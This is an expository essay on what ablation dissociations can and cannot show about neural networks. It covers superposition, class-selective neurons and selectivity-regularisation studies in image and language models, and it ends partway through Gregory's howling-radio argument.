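# What ablation dissociations show in networks with superposition and distributed features

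## What an ablation dissociation is and what it is taken to show

Ablation is a way to study a trained neural network by removing one of its parts and measuring how its behaviour changes. Sometimes the network gets worse at one task but stays about as good at another. Researchers call this a dissociation and commonly read it as evidence about how the network works inside. For example, if a language model without a certain group of neurons makes grammatical errors but still adds numbers correctly, those neurons probably handle grammar.

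The method comes from the study of brain damage. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe it for both brains and artificial networks as silencing some neurons and measuring the effect on the output. Silencing a single neuron is technically hard in an animal, but in an artificial network researchers can silence any neuron and record how every other neuron responds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) recounts the earliest such experiments on networks, in which researchers in the 1980s disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it tends to in brains. In targeted ablation, the experimenter instead disables a part suspected of supporting a particular ability and checks whether that ability suffers.

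For example, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six large language models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. For each task, they ablated the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on it. Accuracy on other tasks from the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, and on tasks from other domains by 2.5%. They also found that tasks within a domain share many of their most important neurons. From these two results, they conclude that language models develop a modular organisation like that of the human brain. Drawing this conclusion about intact networks from measurements of damaged ones requires several assumptions.

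### The parts that researchers remove

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then turns that list into a new one at each successive layer. The list at a given layer is the network's activation there. We can picture it as a point in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the list.

A neuron is one of those axes, and its activation is the number on it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that something in the architecture must make the axes special. Usually this is a function that the network applies to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without something like this, the axes are arbitrary, and it makes little sense to ask what any one of them means. One could multiply the layer's activations by an invertible matrix, build the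 inverse into the next layer's weights, and get a network that has different axes but behaves exactly the same.

Large language models are transformers, and a layer of this arbitrary kind runs through the whole transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each block of the model takes the stream as input, computes something, and adds the result back. A block contains attention heads and a feed-forward, or MLP, layer. The attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, uses them to blend information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. For example, after "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a well-known type of head called an induction head raises the probability that the next word is "sat", because "sat"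 followed "cat" the first time. The MLP layer works on each position separately, and its units are what people usually mean by the neurons of a language model.

A direction in activation space is a unit vector v that can point any way, whether or not it lies along an axis. The dot product h·v measures how much of that direction an activation h contains. A neuron is the special case where v lies along an axis. Several directions together span a subspace.

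All of these are components, meaning parts that an experimenter can intervene on separately. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with a value that no longer carries its information about the current input, and then to let the rest of the network run:

- For a neuron, the experimenter overwrites one number.
- For an attention head, the experimenter overwrites the whole vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
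- For a direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, h′ = h − (h·v)v, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was.
- For the residual stream itself, wholesale removal at some layer would wipe out nearly everything the model has worked out about that position, so researchers remove chosen directions or subspaces of it instead.

To remove a subspace, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, first re-express the activation in new coordinates, arranged so that one block should serve one task and another block a second task. They then set a block to zero and convert the result back to the original coordinates. Millière and Buckner describe an older procedure, iterative nullspace projection, for removing information whose location nobody knows in advance. The experimenter trains a simple classifier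 to detect, say, grammatical number in the activations, removes the directions the classifier relies on, trains a fresh classifier on what remains, and repeats.

The replacement value can be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another input, and the choice can change the result.

### Single and double dissociations

In this example, a language model is tested on two tasks. Task A is choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject ("the keys are", not "the keys is"). Task B is adding two-digit numbers. The table gives invented accuracies for the intact model, the model without component C, and the model without component D.

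| | Task A: agreement | Task B: addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 94% | 90% |
| C ablated | 63% | 89% |
| D ablated | 93% | 58% |

The row for C shows a selective loss, also called a single dissociation, in which A drops and B stays about the same. The rows for C and D together show a double dissociation, in which two ablations have crossed effects.

Neuropsychologists have long argued from this pattern. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the principle to the physician Bouillaud in 1825 and credit the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber with its first clear operational definition, in 1955. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, illustrates the argument with two patients known as HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes on both sides, HM could still repeat back six digits but could not commit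 new events to long-term memory. This alone fits the dominant model of the 1960s, in which everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory; HM would have lost only the later stage. KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally, which should have been impossible on that model. Together, the two cases favour a design with a second route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken digits and words.

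HM's case alone would have left open the possibility that both tasks use one system and one of them is harder. The psychologist Tim Shallice, whom Davies quotes, imagines a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This wouldn't imply two reading systems, since rare words are harder and the ability to read them is lost first. The same explanation applies to networks, and it could account for the row for C in the table if agreement is more fragile than addition.

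The row for D rules out that explanation, but only because of how the numbers compare down the columns. Agreement is better without D than without C (93% against 63%), while addition is better without C (89% against 58%). If both ablations only reduced one shared resource, D's more than C's, and no task improved as the resource shrank, the model without D would do no better than the model without C on either task. Comparing only along the rows gives weaker evidence. Two damaged systems can differ in which task they do better on simply because performance on one task holds up under light damage and then collapses, while performance on the other declines steadily.

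Teuber thought that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" of specific function. Davies disagrees, and denies that neuropsychologists ever needed such a rule. He says they infer to the best explanation, as other scientists do. They infer separate systems because these explain the crossed pattern better than the available alternatives do, and a better alternative could still turn up. Systems that share some parts can also produce the pattern. A single system with two parts can produce it too, even when both parts serve both tasks, if each task relies more on a different part.

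A neuropsychologist comparing HM and KF has to assume that their two brains had the same design before the injuries. An experimenter working on a network doesn't need this assumption, because they can ablate C, restore it, and then ablate D in the same model.

### Features and the neurons that carry them

A lesion argument depends on some view of what a component contains. The usual unit of content is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image, a plural subject, or a passage in French. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions of "feature" without committing to one, but in their working model each feature has its own direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

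If every feature had its own neuron, ablating a neuron would remove exactly one feature. In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Many representations are also distributed, with one feature carried by many neurons. The same network can have both properties.

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, because a strong activation along one direction also produces a weak activation along directions that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues showed that small ReLU networks learn this arrangement when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, so any two rarely appear together.

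Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. For example, suppose two neurons represent two features, "this text is in French", with strength p, and "this text is about cooking", with strength q. If the first neuron's activation is p + q and the second's is p − q, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, though not aligned with the individual neurons. Half the sum of the two activations gives p exactly, and half the difference gives q. Removing the first neuron would damage both features, while removing the direction (1, 1) would delete "French" and leave "cooking" intact. Adding a third feature to the same two neurons would create superposition, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

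Saha and colleagues make a related distinction for whole computations. If a rotation like the one in this example spreads two independent computations over every neuron in a layer, each computation still has its own subspace. A distributed code is therefore compatible with separate functions, but it does not guarantee them, since a network can spread its features widely and have no subspace that serves only one task.

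### The argument from selective loss

The reasoning starts from the observation that removing C lowers performance on A but not on B. Drawing a conclusion about the intact network from this requires five premises.

1. The loss is specific when researchers check it against a fair range of tasks and controls.
2. The removal only subtracts C's contribution.
3. The rest of the network carries on as before.
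4. C is a proper unit, so that what it carries belongs to one function.
5. What the network loses is what C was doing.

The conclusion is that C implements a separable function A, meaning that one can remove or change A without altering the network's other computations.

The first premise depends on how much the experimenter measured. B is only one task, and C might also serve other abilities that nobody tested. Teuber's evidence, for example, suggested that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch, but he had no data on whether they serve the recognition of sound patterns. The first premise also requires controls. Removing any parameters may do harm, so *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model, one with the chosen parameters removed and one with random parameters removed. Ablations also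 differ in severity, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) controls for this by measuring how far each ablation shifts the model's next-word probabilities overall.

The second and third premises have an earlier version in neuropsychology, which Davies discusses as subtractivity. This is the assumption that damage can delete or impair parts of a system but cannot add new ones, and that the surviving parts keep working as before, as far as the damage allows. For a network, the assumption divides into two premises. Premise 2 concerns the replacement value, which later layers receive as input like any other activation, and which must remove C's information without introducing a disturbance of its own. Premise 3 concerns what those layers then do.

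Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives an everyday example of what premise 3 rules out. A person uses their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If that hand is injured, they can no longer write properly, but they can still pick fruit with their left. An observer who saw only these results would wrongly conclude that the right hand is used only for writing.

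Premise 4 is about where the experimenter draws the boundary of C. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional picture, in which a functional architecture is a set of discrete components connected by pathways, and each component has its own function or type of representation. The boundaries in that picture are already part of the system, but in a network the experimenter chooses them, and a single neuron might hold parts of several functions or only a small part of one.

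The fifth premise links the lost ability to the removed part. Suppose C only passes along which token came before the current one, and agreement depends on that information more than addition does. Removing C would then produce the result in the middle row of the table, even though C never computes whether a subject is singular or plural.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold, and the experiments described below test them all.

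A researcher who doubts some of the premises can still draw a weaker conclusion from the same data. In rising order of strength, the candidates are:

1. **C affects A on these inputs.** This says little more than the measurement does. With the test sentences and the replacement value that the experimenter used, agreement got worse. The main claim of *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) is close to this level: damage to attention layers and damage to feed-forward layers lead to different kinds of faulty output, and the paper expressly disclaims any suggestion that the models have aphasia (the loss of language after brain injury) in the clinical sense.
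2. **A needs C.** The model cannot reach its normal accuracy on agreement without C, whatever the test sentences and whatever reasonable value stands in for C's activation.
3. **A needs C more than B does.** This is a comparison, and it allows that addition uses C as well, only less, or in a way that tolerates its loss.
4. **C computes A.** Now the claim is about what C does in the intact model. C takes in something about the subject and produces the choice of verb form, or at least the step that settles it.
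5. **A is separable from B.** This covers all the machinery behind the two tasks, including parts that nobody ablated.

The fourth and fifth are not always both true in practice. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablation isolates discrete circuits for distinct language functions, but that the resulting impairments are highly entangled with one another. Chater uses food allergies to explain why the fifth should be kept separate from all the others. If one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, that is a perfect double dissociation. Yet the same digestive system handles both foods, except for some small chemical difference that probably comes late in the process.

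## Class-selective neurons and the damage done by removing them

Experimenters often choose which neurons to ablate by looking at what each one responds to. If a neuron in an image classifier is active for photographs of beds and little else, a natural hypothesis is that the network uses it to recognise beds and would recognise them less well without it.

Experiments since 2018 have shown that a neuron's class selectivity (how strongly it prefers one class) is an unreliable guide to its causal importance (how much the network's behaviour changes without it). In some layers, removing the most selective neurons does less harm than removing neurons at random. Whether selectivity predicts importance depends on the layer, how the network was trained, and above all which behaviour the experimenter measures.

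### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a neuron's activation over the test images of that class. The class with the highest average is the neuron's preferred class. The index compares this average, μ_max, with the neuron's mean response to all the other classes, μ_other:

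selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 6 on cat images and 2 on all other images. Its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron with the same mean for every class would score 0, and one that was active only for cats would score 1. The index stays between these limits because the activations are measured after a ReLU and are never negative.

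Because the index is a ratio, a neuron with means of 0.06 and 0.02 also scores 0.5, even if its activations are too small to make much difference to later layers. The index also gives low scores to neurons that separate groups of classes. With ten equally common classes, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on five of them and 0 on the other five. Its mean over the nine non-preferred classes is 40/9, or about 4.4, so its selectivity is about 0.38. A neuron that is active for exactly one of the ten classes scores 1, yet the five-class neuron provides more information about the class. Its activation always halves the possibilities, which provides 1 bit. The one-class neuron's activation usually rules out only one class, and provides about 0.47 bits on average.

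Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, pointing out that a neuron with a little information about every class would get a low score. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation narrows down the class, and got much the same results.

### Damage to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). In a convolutional network, each filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. They treated each feature map as one unit, averaging over the grid to compute its selectivity and removing the entire grid at once. "Unit" below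 means either a single neuron or a feature map.

They set each unit's activation to zero in turn (which did less damage than setting it to the mean) and recorded how much the test loss rose. They then compared the ranking of units by selectivity with the ranking by damage, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Morcos and colleagues measured the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage done by removing it. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and removing a highly selective unit often did very little damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones. When the researchers looked at each layer separately, nearly all of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from early layers.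 In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the activations in a layer during training. Units in the networks with batch normalisation were much less selective, and these networks were more robust to losing many units. From these results, they suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

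The ablation results alone don't support the first suggestion. A negative correlation means that removing a selective unit does less damage than removing another unit. If the unit were harmful, removing it should improve the network, which is a stronger claim.

Some units matter more than others, and there are ways to guess which, but class selectivity isn't a good one. Earlier work on pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller, had found that a filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, predicts how much damage its removal will do. Morcos and colleagues found that the L1 norm was unrelated to class selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

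Their most important caveat is that they tested selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects fur might respond to cats, dogs and bears alike, so its class selectivity would be low even though it was highly selective for fur. There is some evidence that this distinction matters. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a 2018 study by Ukita that measured how selectively units responded to edges of a particular orientation. Removing the most orientation-selective units impaired classification more than removing the least selective ones did. An edge at a given angle can be useful for recognising almost anything, so it isn't surprising that a unit devoted to it would matter to average performance.

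### Damage to individual classes

A unit that responds only to beds should matter mostly for pictures with beds. Test loss over all classes is a poor way to detect this, as a reply from another group showed.

For part of *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. When they removed it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

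Both can be true because each class is a small share of the test set, which has 200 images for each of 365 classes, or 73,000 in all. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels means that the network got 46 more images wrong, which is 0.06% of the total. The loss on bedrooms is another 30 images, or 0.04%. The overall drop of 0.2 points is about 146 images, so ignoring rounding, these two classes account for roughly half of it. Even if removing a unit completely destroyed the network's ability to recognise one class, the errors on that class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

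The bed unit was fairly typical. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

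That last figure may be inflated, because Zhou and colleagues looked at 365 classes for each unit and reported the worst-hit one. Even if removing a unit changed the network's answers only slightly and at random, the largest of 365 noisy drops could still look impressive.

Their random-rotation control deals with this. They rotated a layer's activations at random and set one of the new coordinates to zero, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. Random directions are subject to the same noise as units, and they picked the worst-hit class from the same 365. Removing a unit still hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, both in AlexNet and in ResNet18, a newer network. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. So the concentrated losses aren't just noise, and units differ in some way from random directions. The control doesn't show that units are the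 best directions to remove, since a carefully chosen direction might affect a single class even more selectively.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. Their plots are easy to misread because they show losses as negative numbers, so a loss of 20 points is −20. The first result therefore appears as a positive correlation between selectivity and the change in accuracy, and the second as a strong negative correlation. The L1 norm predicted both kinds of damage.

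A unit's class selectivity helps predict which class will be hurt most by removing the unit, but it often fails to identify that class. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, using units from three trained copies of AlexNet, and tested it on units from two others. The classifier was right for 38% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. For the remaining units, an experimenter who checked only the predicted class would have missed the largest loss.

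They also removed several units together, at each step choosing the remaining unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the chosen units' effect, because they were selected for the same drop in accuracy that is reported. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that a class depends heavily on a small group of units. One could easily miss this dependence by removing units one at a time or by looking only at average accuracy.

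Training also affects how concentrated the damage is. In one version of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its units in each training batch so that the network could not depend on any particular unit. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class than it did without dropout, and fewer of the layer's units responded to a recognisable concept. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Removing units from the fourth layer, which had no dropout, did more damage to individual classes than in the original network. Batch normalisation made the damage less concentrated in all the layers. These networks perform the same task with the same or nearly the same architecture, but a researcher who ablated single units in each would reach quite different conclusions about how specialised the units are.

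### Removing units in order of selectivity

Removing a single neuron can also be misleading when several neurons carry similar information, because removing one then does little, whatever it responds to. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed neurons cumulatively. They ranked the neurons by some measure, removed them one by one from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and tracked the rise in classification error.

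The experiments used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with results averaged over 35 or 50 training runs per set-up. One of the rankings used mutual information. Another used a different measure of class selectivity, based on how far the distribution of a neuron's activations on one class departs from its distribution over all classes.

Ranking all the neurons of an MNIST network together gave results that resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the neurons with the *least* information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random, and the effect was severe in networks trained with dropout. But when the neurons in each layer of a ReLU network were ranked separately, removing the most informative or most selective ones generally did the most harm.

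This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Here is an invented example with four neurons in two layers.

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| c | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

In each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage. But over all four neurons, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, because neurons in layer 2 are more selective than those in layer 1 and removing them matters less. Real networks have both tendencies. Neurons in early layers respond to general features that later layers combine, so they have low selectivity scores, yet all later layers depend on them. Amjad and colleagues concluded that one shouldn't compare selectivity across layers at all.

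Amjad and colleagues thought that pooling units across layers explained their conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues examined the layers of their convolutional networks separately and found either no relationship between selectivity and damage or a negative one. Pooling might account for the near-zero correlation on MNIST, where the network was also fully connected. For CIFAR-10, a likelier factor is batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. Amjad and colleagues found that with batch normalisation, or with sigmoid activations instead of ReLUs, selectivity predicted damage only weakly even within a layer. The ablation methods also differed, as one group removed one unit at a time and the other removed many.

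Cumulative ablation can show which neurons are sufficient for a task, as well as which are necessary. In the third hidden layer of one CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing these 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, classification failed completely only after about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons were removed, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. The number of neurons sufficient for a task may therefore be much smaller than the number that must be removed to abolish performance.

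No ranking of individual neurons can succeed in every case, because the information may be in a combination of neurons, as in a simple example from Amjad and colleagues. Suppose two neurons are each either 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and an image belongs to class A if the two activations are equal and to class B if they differ. Each neuron has a mean activation of 0.5 on both classes, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both 0, but the two neurons together determine the class exactly. If we set one of them to zero, the other can't predict the class by itself, and accuracy falls to 50%. An experimenter who used selectivity to choose which neurons to remove would not have chosen either.

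### Training networks to be more or less selective

All these experiments remove neurons from a network that has already been trained. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, they can only show the effect of removing a neuron from a network that was trained with it. A drop in accuracy shows that this network relies on the neuron, but another network might have done equally well without any class-selective neuron like it. If accuracy doesn't drop, we can't conclude that selectivity is useless, because other neurons may carry the same information.

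They therefore changed the training instead. A classifier normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity)

Mean selectivity is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, and then over the layers. The index is differentiable, so gradient descent can raise or lower it during training. Training discourages selective units when α is negative, because they add to the loss, and encourages them when α is positive. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, where units have to be selective because each one represents a class.

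Their main experiment used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 20 training runs for each value of α. With α = 0, mean selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Stronger penalties gradually cancelled this gain. At α = −3, where selectivity was 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, and it was clearly worse when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

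On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but even large reductions lowered it only slightly. ResNet20 could lose about 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and losing about 95% lowered accuracy by around 2%. In a network modelled on VGG16, a fivefold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by half a percent.

Encouraging selectivity was much worse. Even the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. They ruled out the explanation that units were becoming selective by being inactive on nearly all images, because most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs when accuracy had already dropped noticeably.

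A network could satisfy the penalty without changing what it represents. A rotation could mix two selective units, as in the earlier example of French and cooking, so that each responded to both classes and scored lower on selectivity. The next layer could still use the original selective directions. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

First, they compared activations using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that rotation doesn't affect. If the penalty merely rotated the representation, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as it resembles another penalised one. It didn't, except at the weakest penalty for ResNet18. Second, they searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the network hadn't just moved its selectivity to other directions.

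In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed. That makes sense because the output layer must determine the class from its input. So these networks don't need much of their class selectivity in single units or, in earlier layers, in any direction, but they do need directions that distinguish the classes near the output.

This experiment shows, as ablation can't, that a convolutional network can classify images well without learning units as selective as the ones it ordinarily learns. ResNet18 ordinarily learns units that are more selective than is best for classifying Tiny ImageNet. But the experiment can't show whether an ordinary network uses its selective units, which is what ablation tests, because a network trained under the penalty is a different network. AlexNet could rely on its bed unit to recognise youth hostels even if another network could recognise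 them equally well without one.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity during training to investigate why networks learn so much of it. They divided a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet into four successive groups of layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It fell again over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

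Ranadive and colleagues also ran cumulative ablations at different points in training. In a fully trained network, removing the most selective units did less harm than removing units in random order in the first three groups, but more harm in the last. In the first and third groups, removing the selective units did more harm earlier in training than later, though still less than random removal. The second group showed this trend less clearly. The researchers take this to mean that much of the selectivity in the earlier layers of a fully trained network is left over from the start of training.

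To test whether the early peak is useful, they applied a strong version of Leavitt and Morcos's penalty (α = −20) to the first three groups. The network became clearly less accurate when the penalty applied from the start of training, but did nearly as well as an ordinary network when it applied only from the fifth epoch. Delaying the penalty by just one epoch avoided most of the loss in accuracy. They conclude that selectivity is crucial in the first epoch and largely dispensable after that.

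Calling early selectivity "crucial" is a little strong. In another run, Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity for the first four epochs and then removed the penalty, and the network recovered its lost accuracy by epoch 20. Missing the early peak did lasting damage only when the penalty also stayed on. With a mild penalty, α = −1, even suppressing selectivity from the start made little difference, which fits the earlier results of Leavitt and Morcos. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early selectivity helps because the network is nearly linear at first, and later layers use crude class detectors in the earlier ones. They found that early and late layers have similar activations during the first epochs, but they present the rest as speculation.

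### Selective neurons in language models

The work described so far is on image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. A language model has no fixed list of classes, so researchers instead look for neurons that respond selectively to a language, a topic or a grammatical role. Early results were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. They also cite a study by Donnelly and Roegiest from the same year, in which removing a well-known neuron that tracks whether a product review is positive or negative had no consistent effect on performance.

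In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared neurons that respond strongly with neurons that appear to matter. They looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 open-weight language models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. They set the top-ranked neurons for one language to zero, then measured the loss on 44 new sentences in each language.

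Wu and colleagues' main ranking estimates each neuron's causal effect. If a neuron has activation a and the model's loss is L, then setting a to zero should change the loss by roughly −a × ∂L/∂a. This estimate would be exact if the loss were a linear function of a, and one backward pass through the model gives it for every neuron. They ranked neurons by the average size of this product. As a check, they also ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more active each neuron is in one language than in the other.

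With the causal ranking, removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Only those five therefore showed a double dissociation in which both effects were statistically significant. With the activity ranking, each effect was significant in seven of nine models.

Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry between the languages flipped, but judging by their counts, it seems to have vanished. They explain the disagreement by arguing that a neuron can be highly active for a language without the model depending on it. This could explain why the activity ranking failed to find a Chinese effect in two models, but not why it did better at finding an English effect. Perhaps neurons that matter a great deal for English matter for text in general, so removing them hurts both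 languages, but this is a guess. The comparison does show that two reasonable ways of picking out "the English neurons" can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has any.

They also report a test that adds two selective losses: the extra harm to Chinese from removing Chinese neurons, and the extra harm to English from removing English neurons. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. But a large effect in one half can make the sum positive even if the other half is zero or negative. For Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese half was +8.8 and the English half was −4.2. The negative figure would mean that removing this model's "English" neurons hurt Chinese more than English, although it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. A positive sum is therefore weaker evidence than a double dissociation.

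Selectivity itself is easy to overestimate. A language model has so many neurons that some will seem to prefer any given concept by chance in a small sample of text. Wu and colleagues picked the neurons that best distinguished particular concepts, such as Paris, and then tested them on new text. In one representative model, the gap between a neuron's responses to its concept and to other text fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2. For several concepts, the gap on new text was no larger than for made-up concepts. Some neurons that appear selective may therefore turn out to be unimportant because they were never very selective.

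Another study, Griffiths and Musolesi's *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), found that removing selective neurons can improve a model. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and looked for neurons selective for semantic roles, such as the agent of an action (who did it) or its time (when). They removed the neurons for one role, fine-tuned the model to answer questions about who did what to whom, and scored it on questions about that role. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, compared with a model with no neurons removed.

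| Transformer parameters | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent neurons removed, change on agent questions | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time neurons removed, change on time questions | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |

Removing the agent neurons made the two smaller models worse at questions about agents but improved the two larger ones, the largest by a wide margin. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that the agent neurons of larger models interfere with the task or duplicate information held elsewhere. Removing time neurons lowered the score on time questions at every size.

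These numbers are tentative, since each comes from a single fine-tuning run. The 14.4-point gain on agent questions took the largest model from a low starting score of 9.6% to 24.0%. Before removal, that model scored 5.4% overall on the questions used for these ablations, whereas a model of the same size scored 65.8% on the full validation set. The scores for time questions are all multiples of 1/41. If there were 41 such questions, each of the consistent losses in the second row of the table would amount to one or two answers.

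The agent result is better supported. Griffiths and Musolesi report that the effect of removing agent neurons also weakened or reversed as the models got larger in two older language model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. They used five runs each, with random neurons as a control. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, which is still very small for a language model.

They removed the neurons before fine-tuning, which gave the models a chance to learn the task without them, so the experiment is partly like Leavitt and Morcos's. It shows that a model can learn to answer questions about agents as well or better without these neurons. If they had removed the neurons from a model that had already learned the task, the score might well have fallen.

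### Important for what?

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measure importance differently. AlexNet's bed unit is unimportant for average accuracy over 365 kinds of place but important for recognising youth hostels. A claim that a neuron is important is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour, the inputs, and whether the network had a chance to learn without the neuron.

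If Zhou and colleagues had looked only at overall accuracy, they would have concluded that the bed unit does almost nothing. But anyone who measures 365 behaviours and reports the worst-hit one will find a selective loss for almost any unit they remove. It is safer to choose the behaviour in advance, or to choose it on one set of inputs and measure the loss on another, with a random removal of the same size as a control.

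## Being needed for a task and performing it

Suppose an experimenter takes the precautions from the previous section and finds that ablating component C damages task A and spares task B. The network needs C for A, but C may not perform A, because a network can need a component for many other reasons. The result therefore doesn't establish premise 5's claim that what the network loses is what C was doing.

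### The howling radio

The best-known argument against this step comes from the psychologist Richard Gregory, and people usually trace it to his *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961). He restated it much later in an interview for Web of Stories. If you take a part out of a radio, the radio might howl, but this doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. Gregory thought many neurologists made this mistake when they saw a symptom after damage to a brain region and concluded that the region had been preventing it.

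The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The behaviour of an intact machine comes from all its parts working together.
2. After a part is gone, the behaviour comes from the remaining parts, which Gregory calls a "modified total system".
3. Each remaining part may also work differently, because its surroundings have changed.
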